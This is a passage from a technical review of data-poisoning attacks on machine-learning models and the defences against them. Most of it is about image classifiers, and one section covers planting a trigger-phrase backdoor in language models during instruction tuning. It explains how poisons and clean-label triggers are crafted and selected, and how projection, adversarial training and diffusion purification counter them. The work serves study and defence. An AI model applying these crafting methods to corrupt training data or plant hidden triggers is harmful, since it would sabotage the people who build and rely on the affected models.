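The altered images are harder to classify, so they continue to change the model's parameters during training. Much of that change goes towards learning the trigger, because it is the only thing the images all share. With perturbations of up to 16/255 on 75 airplanes, or 1.5% of the class, the trigger worked on more than 70% of test images from other classes, but it almost never worked without the perturbations.

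Adversarial perturbations worked better than blending, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the features left in the image. A blended picture has only weak features of any kind, so the network can classify it with a small weight on the trigger. An adversarially perturbed airplane has strong features of another class, so the network has to give the trigger enough weight to outweigh them. The attack depends on that weight when the attacker puts the trigger on a clear photograph of a truck.

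Clean accuracy showed no apparent change as long as some images of the target class lacked the trigger, because the network still had to recognise those airplanes by their appearance. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image of the target class, clean accuracy fell by up to 10 points. The network had come to rely entirely on the trigger, so without it the network misclassified the whole class, which is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. This is the same failure as in unlearnable examples, but confined to a single class.

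A theorem by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, has the same dependence on coverage. If a share $\alpha$ of the target class carries the trigger, then with high probability

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{training error} \;+\; \text{a term that shrinks as the dataset grows}$$

The proof picks out a subset of the training data that is still a fair sample of clean images and applies the standard theory to it. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the number of target-class images in that subset falls toward zero, and both the multiplier and the second term grow without limit. The multiplier is 6 when half the class is poisoned and 202 when 99% is. For a network the size of ResNet-18 and only 50,000 images, the second term is far above 1 even at low $\alpha$, so the theorem guarantees nothing about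 the accuracies in these experiments.

The experiments in the same paper are more informative because they apply the perturbations used in availability attacks to very few images. Yu, Liu and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. A ResNet-18 kept 92% clean accuracy with adversarial perturbations and 91% with error-minimising noise, compared with 93% for clean training. When applied to every training image, each of these perturbations drastically lowers the same kind of network's clean accuracy, even at 8/255.

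Neither worked well as a trigger alone, with success rates of 22% and 30%. Yu, Liu and colleagues then put error-minimising noise in one corner and adversarial perturbations elsewhere, which raised the success rate to 93% and left clean accuracy at 91%. This follows the same logic as Turner and colleagues' attack, since one part makes the picture misleading and the other supplies an easy alternative.

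### Mixing in clean images

A small amount of clean data can undo most of the damage of an availability attack. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of clean images, adding adversarial perturbations to the rest. They compared the result with training on the clean images alone:

| Share of clean images | Clean images only | Clean and poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
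| None | – | 6.25% |
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The first 5,000 clean images raise clean accuracy by 79 points. On ImageNet, training on a mix of clean and poisoned images also gave accuracy close to that of training on the clean images alone. With 10% clean data, for example, accuracy was 47.81% with the poisoned images and 45.18% without them.

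The gradient again explains this result. Suppose the network has learned to classify the poisoned 90% by their perturbations, with almost no loss, but can only guess on the clean 10%. A guess among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the average loss over the dataset is about 0.23, and almost all of it comes from clean images. The only way to lower the loss further is to learn something that works without the perturbations. The network could memorise the 5,000 clean images, but networks trained on 5,000 ordinary photographs usually learn features that carry over to new ones. From then on, training is much like training on the clean images alone, which is why the two columns are so similar.

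Fowl and colleagues do not report training accuracies for the mixtures. A ResNet-18 would presumably reach about 100% on all of them, as it does on clean data and on fully poisoned data, so it would be more useful to measure how quickly it fits each kind of image.

The poisoned images raise accuracy by three points when clean data is scarce and lower it by about 0.3 points when clean data is plentiful. To a victim, they are about as useful as no data. That may be enough for owners who only want to keep their photographs from being useful, but it does little to lower the accuracy of a model that has another source of images.

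### Attacks designed for partial poisoning

In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) compared seven availability attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was between 8.2% and 21.8% when every training image was poisoned, but between 86.4% and 93.8% when 80% were, even though most of the attacks had a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual one.

They suggest that the attacker's two-level objective conflicts with itself once the training set includes clean images. The attacker wants a high loss on clean photographs, but the victim's training now lowers the loss on a sample of those photographs.

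Their parameter matching attack avoids this by giving the attacker a different goal. The attacker first trains a deliberately bad model on a mixture of clean images and images with random wrong labels. The attacker then perturbs the correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the parameters in the same way as training on the mislabelled ones. If $\theta_t$ are the parameters of the model trained on perturbed images after $t$ steps and $\theta^{\text{bad}}_t$ those of the bad model, the perturbations minimise

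$$\frac{\|\theta^{\text{bad}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{bad}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{bad}}_{t}\|^2}$$

The denominator keeps the measure useful late in training, when the parameters change very little from one step to the next.

| Share of images poisoned | Clean accuracy, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy, budget 25/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
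| 80% | 90.9% | 60.2% |

With the large budget, these images harm what the network learns from clean ones. When the attacker knew which clean images the victim had, a network trained on 10,000 clean images and 40,000 poisoned ones reached 57.8% accuracy. Fowl and colleagues' network reached 87.90% when trained on 10,000 clean images alone, so the victim would have done much better without the poisoned images. But at the usual budget, Yu and Sakuma's attack does little more than the others.

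This attack probably doesn't make training easier. Wrong labels slow training, and perturbations that imitate wrong labels should do the same. Yu and Sakuma compare only clean accuracies, so this is still a prediction. If it is right, clean-label poisoning can lower clean accuracy without planting an easily learned feature, but it then needs larger perturbations, and training accuracy should not rise quickly.

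Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, also lower overall accuracy without planting a pattern. Every classifier misclassifies some natural images, and Zhao and Lao train a generative network to produce more images of that kind, with labels that look right to a person. These images should be harder to fit than ordinary ones, since classifiers already get similar images wrong.

### Deferred poisoning

An attacker can also perturb the whole training set and try to keep clean accuracy normal. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian et al., AAAI 2026) describes an attack meant to produce a model that passes its tests but fails when its inputs change slightly, for example because of fog or a hostile user.

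The idea depends on the curvature of the loss around each image. If every pixel value of an image $x$ changes slightly, by a list of amounts $h$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\ell(x+h)-\ell(x)\;\approx\;\nabla\ell(x)\cdot h+\tfrac12\,h^{\top}Hh$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. When the network fits $x$ well, the gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ is close to zero, so the second term determines how the loss changes near $x$.

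For example, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step gives $h$ a length of about 0.22. With a curvature of 10 in that direction, the loss rises by about 0.24, and a confident network is still right. With a curvature of 100, it rises by about 2.4, which is enough to turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one. Training accuracy and clean accuracy don't show this difference because they are measured only on the unchanged images, where the loss is the same in both cases.

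To produce this curvature, the attacker alternates between training a crafting model to fit both the clean and the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations. The adjustments keep the loss low while making the sum of the squared entries of $H$ as large as possible. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries and takes about 8 seconds to compute. He et al. instead measure how $H$ acts on a single direction, which takes about 0.008 seconds.

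Deferred poisoning makes models more sensitive to altered inputs. In tests by He and colleagues, an adversary changed CIFAR-10 images by one brightness step. VGG-16 networks classified 65% of these images correctly after clean training, but 14% after deferred poisoning with a perturbation budget of only 3/255. The gap was smaller with random Gaussian noise, where accuracy was 80% after clean training and 45% after poisoning.

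The claim that accuracy stays normal is only partly true. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 scored 72% with or without the poison. On CIFAR-10, the poison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 81% to 76% and VGG-16's from 89% to 75%. A larger perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 67%. He et al. argue that training and validation accuracy stay consistent with each other, but they report no training accuracies.

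Even so, 67% is far above the 27% that error-minimising noise left in the same test at 8/255. Both attacks alter every training image and keep every label correct. The results probably differ because the deferred attack's crafting model also has to fit clean images, which should discourage perturbations that replace the natural features.

### Poisoned text in instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to make language models judge any text that mentioned a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", to be positive. They attacked the models during instruction tuning, in which a model trains on many tasks written as plain-language instructions.

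Their clean-label poisons were genuinely positive texts that contained the phrase. To choose them, they worked out which texts would have the most influence on a simple model that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If the trigger phrase appears $x_T$ times in a text labelled positive, the gradient on its weight $w_T$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the whole text, with high scores meaning positive. The pull on the weight is strong when the phrase appears often and the model wrongly expects the text to be negative. The attacker therefore looks for lukewarm reviews that repeat the phrase. Turner and colleagues had to create images whose content was a poor guide to the label, but Wan and colleagues could find such texts in existing datasets.

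With 100 clean-label poisons among roughly 5,000 training examples, the model classified 55.6% of negative texts with the phrase as positive. The figure rose to 71.6% with 200 poisons and 77.6% with 400. When the attacker could also use wrong labels, it was 92.8% with 100 poisons.

The models learned the trigger more slowly than the ordinary tasks, the reverse of what happens with unlearnable images. After two of the ten epochs, validation accuracy was only 4.5 points below its final level, but the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% at the end. At that stage, half of the poisons were among the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss.

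However, Wan and colleagues measured this with the mislabelled poisons, and wrong labels slow training in image classifiers too. They also tracked success on new tasks, not training accuracy. The slow learning could therefore come from the labels, the small number of poisons, or the time the trigger takes to carry over to other tasks. A direct comparison with the image results would need the training loss on both correctly labelled poisons and ordinary examples from the same run.

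### Conditions for the effect

The attacks that do show the effect have four things in common:

1. The planted feature covers nearly all the training images of a class. A few thousand clean images are enough to keep the natural features in use. Coverage matters class by class, which is why a trigger on every airplane damages only the recognition of airplanes.
2. The feature is consistent with the label. Random noise that differs from image to image does little harm even when it covers the whole dataset, because it predicts nothing.
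3. The victim network learns the feature more easily than it learns the natural ones. Whether it does depends on the network as well as the attack, as with autoregressive noise.
4. The feature is absent from the images on which people use the model, or it appears there with a different class, as the "cat" features do after adversarial poisoning.

The training data is easier to fit when the attacker's patterns are widespread, consistent and easy to learn. Their absence from clean images doesn't affect training, but clean accuracy would not fall if clean images contained the same patterns. If every camera added the attacker's "frog" pattern to its pictures of frogs, and did the same for every other class, the poisoned model would work almost perfectly.

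## What detection and repair show about the cause

If a planted feature causes both the easy fit and the failure on clean images, removing it should make the poisoned training set harder to fit and raise clean accuracy. Methods for detecting and repairing poisoned data can be used to test this. But their inventors mostly wanted to help victims, so papers on these methods usually report clean accuracy and only occasionally report how well a network fits the repaired data.

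### Training a network that is too simple

Zhu and colleagues turned the linear fits described earlier into a test for poisoning. The victim trains a linear model, or a two-layer network with a hidden layer as wide as the input, on the suspect dataset. The test needs no clean images and flags the whole dataset if training accuracy is above 70%.

The detection test needs a weak network, because a three-layer network fits clean images too well for the test to distinguish them from poisoned ones. The two-layer network fit 57.33% of the images in clean CIFAR-10 and more than 70% of the images in 17 of the 18 poisoned versions that Zhu and colleagues tried. With this network, the test missed only contrastive poisoning. With a linear model, it also missed autoregressive noise and ADVIN, the poison built for adversarial training.

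The 70% threshold suits CIFAR-10 but not every dataset. A linear model classifies about 90% of handwritten digits correctly, so the test would flag clean digits as poisoned. A victim has to know roughly how well a simple network should do on clean data of the same kind.

### Shifting the brightness

For their other test, Zhu and colleagues split the suspect dataset into a training part and a validation part. They shift every pixel value in the training part up or down by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they train a ResNet-18 on these very bright or very dark images and measure its accuracy on the validation images, which keep their normal brightness. They again classify the dataset as poisoned if accuracy is above 70%.

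A network trained on darkened clean images got 49.08% of normal images right, and one trained on brightened images got 42.12%. With darkened images, accuracy stayed above 90% for 15 of the 18 poisons, even though the shift is sixteen times the usual perturbation budget. The shift turns many pixels black or white, which ruins much of the photograph. The planted pattern probably survives because it covers the whole image, so the network can still recognise it from the remaining pixels.

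Contrastive poisoning scored 81.31% on this test, so the ResNet-18 had found an easy feature that the two-layer network could not use. The test did not detect CUDA, an attack that applies filters to the images instead of adding a small pattern, but the two-layer network detected it. Together, the two tests detected all 18 attacks.

The brightness test also works on partly poisoned data. When 60% of the images carried a perturbation, accuracy was between 73% and 79% for the five poisons tested. This is close to the score of about 80% expected if the network is right on nearly all the poisoned validation images and 49% of the clean ones. But the experiments with mixed data showed that a network trained normally on such a mixture would still recognise most clean photographs, so an easy feature can be present, and easy to detect, without doing much harm.

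### Strong augmentation

As described earlier, random resizing, colour changes and greyscale conversion keep the two-layer test from detecting the poison. The same augmentation works as a repair, so this is one of the few cases where fit was measured before and after repair. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for sample-wise error-minimising noise. The first two columns of figures are training accuracies for the two-layer network, and the last is the accuracy on clean data of a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images.

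| Augmentation | Fit to clean images | Fit to poisoned images | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.33% | 99.77% | 10.09% |
| Strong | 27.41% | 27.28% | 75.62% |

Strong augmentation makes clean images harder to fit too, so the relevant figure is the difference between the first two columns. Strong augmentation eliminated the 42-point advantage that poisoned images had under ordinary augmentation, and it raised clean accuracy by 65 points. Clean accuracy also rose with the strength of the colour changes and greyscale conversion, from 44.69% at a fifth of full strength to 66.77% at two fifths.

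Zhu and colleagues got better results by adding noise. They adversarially trained a two-layer network on the poisoned images, computed the noise that raised the network's loss, and added that noise to the images before training a ResNet-18 with strong augmentation. Clean accuracy reached 88.01%.

Adversarial perturbations behaved differently. Under ordinary augmentation, noise that raised the simple network's loss made these images much harder to fit, and accuracy on two detection checks fell from above 80% to below 38%. But the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose only from 14.23% to 28.74%. Zhu and colleagues then tried noise that lowered the simple network's loss. Accuracy on the checks stayed above 90%, so the data remained easy to fit, and clean accuracy rose to 63.99%.

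This is evidence that an easy fit alone does not lower accuracy on clean data. The effect depends on which features make the fit easy. Adversarial perturbations add faint features of the wrong class, such as those of a cat to an image of a dog, and noise that raises the loss probably adds more of them. Noise that lowers the loss probably adds features of the right class, which make the training images easy to fit and also help the model classify clean photographs.

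### Subtracting the planted directions

Orthogonal projection is a more precise repair, which *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* introduced in 2023. On CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 epochs. Its weights form ten patterns of 3,072 numbers, one for each class.
2. Find ten directions, all at right angles to each other, that span the same space as the ten patterns.
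3. Measure how far each image extends along each direction, and subtract that part.
4. Train a new network on what is left.

If the ten directions are the columns of a matrix $Q$, the repaired image is

$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

The weights are combinations of these directions, so the product of any weight pattern with $x'$ is exactly zero. A linear classifier that fit every poisoned image therefore outputs only its constant terms on the repaired images, giving them all the same scores. This holds by construction, and a different classifier could still use any information left in them.

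Projection works well on class-wise patterns because every image of a class contains the same vector. The linear classifier only has to learn that vector, and subtracting it removes the pattern from all 5,000 images in the class. For class-wise random patterns, projection raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 10.03% to 90.37%. The same procedure on clean images lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%, so the projected poisoned images were about as useful for training as projected clean images.

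On CIFAR-100, poisoned images were more useful for training than clean ones after both had been projected. Projection removes 100 directions on this dataset, one for each class, and training on the projected clean images gave only 26.78% accuracy. Projected images with class-wise random patterns gave 51.23%, up from 1.30% without projection. A linear classifier trained on clean images learns colours and shapes typical of each class, which projection then deletes. On poisoned images it learns mostly the planted patterns, so projection leaves more of the photograph intact. This is good evidence that the planted feature had displaced the natural ones in the linear model.

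A simpler method subtracts from each image the average image of its class, which also contains the planted pattern. For two poisons, this left clean accuracy at about 13%, while projection raised it to 88%. The subtraction requires the label, so it can't be applied to new images, and the model therefore trains on images that no longer resemble the ones it must classify in use.

Projection fails when a linear classifier can't find the planted feature. For adversarial perturbations, clean accuracy rose only from 7.96% to 14.74%, and for robust error-minimising noise it did not rise. In both cases the classifier's weights looked like those learned from clean images, so projection removed the wrong directions.

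The results for autoregressive noise are inconsistent. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* measured 13.03% after projection, but Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured 84.69% in 2026. The two versions of the noise had different size limits, which may explain some of the gap.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't require finding the planted feature. At each training step, it changes each pixel value in the images by up to a radius $r$. These changes can cancel a faint pattern or replace it with another class's, so a network that relies on the pattern has a high loss. A frog's outline often differs from the background by dozens of brightness levels, so a change of eight levels can't erase it.

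The classifier built from coin-flip patterns shows how much of the planted feature survives. Without interference, the pattern gives the correct class an advantage of about $d\epsilon^2$ in the score, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The worst change within the radius reduces this to about

$$d\,\epsilon\,(\epsilon - r)$$

With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the advantage is 3.0 at a radius of zero, 1.5 at 4/255, and zero at 8/255.

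There is also a more general argument, which Zhu and colleagues credit to Tao and others. If the radius is at least as large as the budget, the original photograph is among the images that the adversary could choose. The loss on the worst image can't be smaller than the loss on the original:

$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;\le\; \max_{\|a\|_\infty \le r} \ell(f(x_i+\delta_i+a), y_i)$$

Lowering the right-hand side therefore pushes down a limit on the clean loss, even though the victim never sees the clean image.

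Fowl and colleagues tested defences against class-targeted adversarial perturbations in 2021. A ResNet-18 reached 83.01% clean accuracy with adversarial training and about 7% without any defence, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean data. Adding random noise of the same size as the perturbations gave 6.55%, smoothing the images gave 11.94%, and cutting out patches gave 8.11%. The gap between random noise and adversarial training makes sense because random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value move an image by only about 0.02 along any given direction, while chosen changes can move it by as much as 1.74 if every value changes by the full 8/255.

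The defence itself causes most of the 11-point shortfall from clean training. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 87.16% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The drop is much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs. Adversarial training is also slow because each step requires a search for the most damaging changes to the images.

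Comparing the two repairs helps separate the planted feature from other explanations. The table shows the clean accuracy that *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel, in the same place in every image of a class, with no limit on the size of the change.

| Training images | No defence | Projection | Adversarial training |
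|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 90.16% | 87.16% |
| Class-wise random patterns | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 87.94% | 11.77% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |

Adversarial training fails on the one-pixel shortcut because the change to that pixel is far larger than 8/255, but projection removes it easily because it lies along one direction per class. Adversarial training does work against adversarial perturbations, which are small, while projection fails on them because they are complicated. These results make sense if each repair works when it removes the particular feature that the attacker planted. A general effect, such as making training harder or discouraging memorisation, would not easily explain why each repair fails on a poison that the other can fix.

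### Fit and accuracy at different radii

In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence about how well networks fit poisoned data. They plotted the training loss of networks trained on clean images and of networks trained on images with error-minimising noise, at several adversarial training radii. In ordinary training, the loss was far lower on the poisoned images. The gap shrank as the radius grew, until the two curves coincided.

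Clean accuracy recovered over the same range. For networks trained on the noise, it was 13.20% in ordinary training, 22.08% at a radius of 1/255, 71.43% at 2/255 and 88.62% at 4/255. Networks trained on clean images reached 89.51% at 4/255. The damage to clean accuracy nearly disappeared as the poisoned data stopped being easier to fit, as the planted-feature explanation predicts. However, the curves show loss rather than training accuracy.

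A radius of 4/255 was enough here, although the general argument only covers a radius as large as the budget. Too large a radius can also lower clean accuracy. Without data augmentation, Zhu and colleagues measured 76.53% clean accuracy at 6/255 for a network trained on the same kind of noise, but 61.70% at 16/255.

### Noise built to survive adversarial training

Fu and colleagues used their result to design a stronger attack. If ordinary noise fails because adversarial training raises the loss again, the attacker can look for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst changes. Robust error-minimising noise comes from three nested problems:

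$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le r} \; \ell(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+a_i), y_i)$$

The innermost step finds the changes $a_i$ that raise the loss most, as a victim using adversarial training would. The middle step adjusts the noise $\delta_i$ to lower the resulting loss, and the outer step trains the crafting model. Fu and colleagues also average over random crops and flips of each image while computing the noise. Without this averaging, the noise had almost no effect on an adversarially trained network.

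A ResNet-18 adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255 on data with the robust noise reached 48.16% clean accuracy, about 40 points less than with ordinary error-minimising noise, and its training loss stayed low. So much of the damage to clean accuracy persisted when the data remained easy to fit under adversarial training.

If the victim's radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the victim's changes can cancel the attacker's noise completely, so the attack can't push the loss below the loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues therefore advise a budget larger than the radius. With a budget of 8/255, they tested radii only up to 4/255.

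*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* retested the robust noise in 2023 with different adversarial training settings. With a radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 87.07% clean accuracy, compared with 87.16% when trained the same way on clean images. Some networks had lost little accuracy even at the smaller radius. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a DenseNet-121 lost less than two percentage points.

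Attackers can get around this limit with a larger budget. Zhu and colleagues prove that if coin-flip patterns make a dataset linearly separable at some budget, adding $r$ to that budget, by increasing the magnitude of every value in the pattern by $r$, keeps the dataset separable under adversarial training with radius $r$. Zhu and colleagues use this result to explain why adversarial training at 8/255 fails against poisons with a budget of 16/255.

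### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to restore the original photographs before training. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones in many small steps. The victim deliberately adds random noise to a poisoned image $x_p$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_p + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and a smaller $\alpha$ means more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, with luck, the perturbation too.

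*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding noise never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of poisoned and clean images. The theorem doesn't specify how much noise is enough, and too much destroys the photograph along with the poison. The method therefore uses a moderate amount. After the diffusion model has processed the images, it turns 40% of them grey and adds a little more random noise to every image.

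The separate stages work on different poisons, as the clean accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show:

| Poison | No defence | Diffusion only | Greyscale only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations | 26.16% | 86.63% | 30.95% | 86.13% |
| Autoregressive noise | 10.59% | 83.98% | 37.63% | 87.32% |
| Error-minimising noise | 17.58% | 27.45% | 78.69% | 82.80% |
| Synthetic block patterns | 24.48% | 39.93% | 68.19% | 84.58% |

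Adversarial perturbations and autoregressive noise vary from pixel to pixel, much like the random noise that the diffusion model has learned to remove. Error-minimising noise and block patterns vary more slowly across the image and act mainly through colour. A diffusion model may preserve a faint tint as part of the photograph, but greyscale conversion removes it. Which treatment works depends on the kind of feature the attacker planted, as with projection and adversarial training.

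However, purification brings in outside information. An earlier method, AVATAR, assumes a diffusion model trained on the entire clean training set, which a poisoning victim is unlikely to have. For ECLIPSE, Wang, Hu and colleagues train the diffusion model on clean images equal to 4% of the training set, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Training a classifier directly on those images could also help, since 5,000 clean images undid most of the damage in the earlier mixing experiment. ECLIPSE doesn't need labels for its clean images, but comparing it with training on the same 2,000 images would show how much the purification contributes.

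Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence, ECLIPSE. Using a classifier adapted from the diffusion model's network, they computed noise that kept the loss low after the greyscale and noise treatments. This noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data to 25.93% without a defence, but only to 82.62% with ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE is less effective against filters like CUDA's, whose changes are not limited to a small budget.

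### A stronger poison in 2026

MI-UE, the poison that Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed in 2026 to lower mutual information, resists several of these repairs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at different adversarial radii and measured clean accuracy:

| Adversarial radius | Clean images | Robust error-minimising noise | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 22.94% | 9.95% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 30.64% | 17.39% |
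| 4/255 | 89.77% | 39.45% | 31.79% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 81.91% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 85.99% | 70.56% |

At 8/255, the radius equals the attacker's budget, yet MI-UE still lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points. This is consistent with the general argument for adversarial training, which is only that the clean loss can't exceed the adversarial loss. If the network can't reduce the adversarial loss very far, its clean accuracy can still be poor. The training loss for these runs would show whether that happened, but Zhu, Miao and colleagues report only clean accuracy.

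Projecting out the directions that a linear model uses restored almost all the accuracy lost to class-wise random patterns. With MI-UE, the same projection left accuracy at 19.29%, even though a linear model can fit 99.91% of the MI-UE images. The ResNet-18 must have relied on something else in those images, which is further evidence that linear separability is only part of what makes a poison work.

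Other repairs are much more effective. A network trained on MI-UE images purified with AVATAR's diffusion method reached 86.18% clean accuracy, compared with 89.15% for clean images given the same treatment. A defence based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, gave 81.35%. Compression also lowered accuracy for clean training images, from 94.45% to 82.71%. Since the compressed poisoned images came within 1.4 points of the compressed clean ones, nearly all of the poison's damage had come from detail that compression removed.
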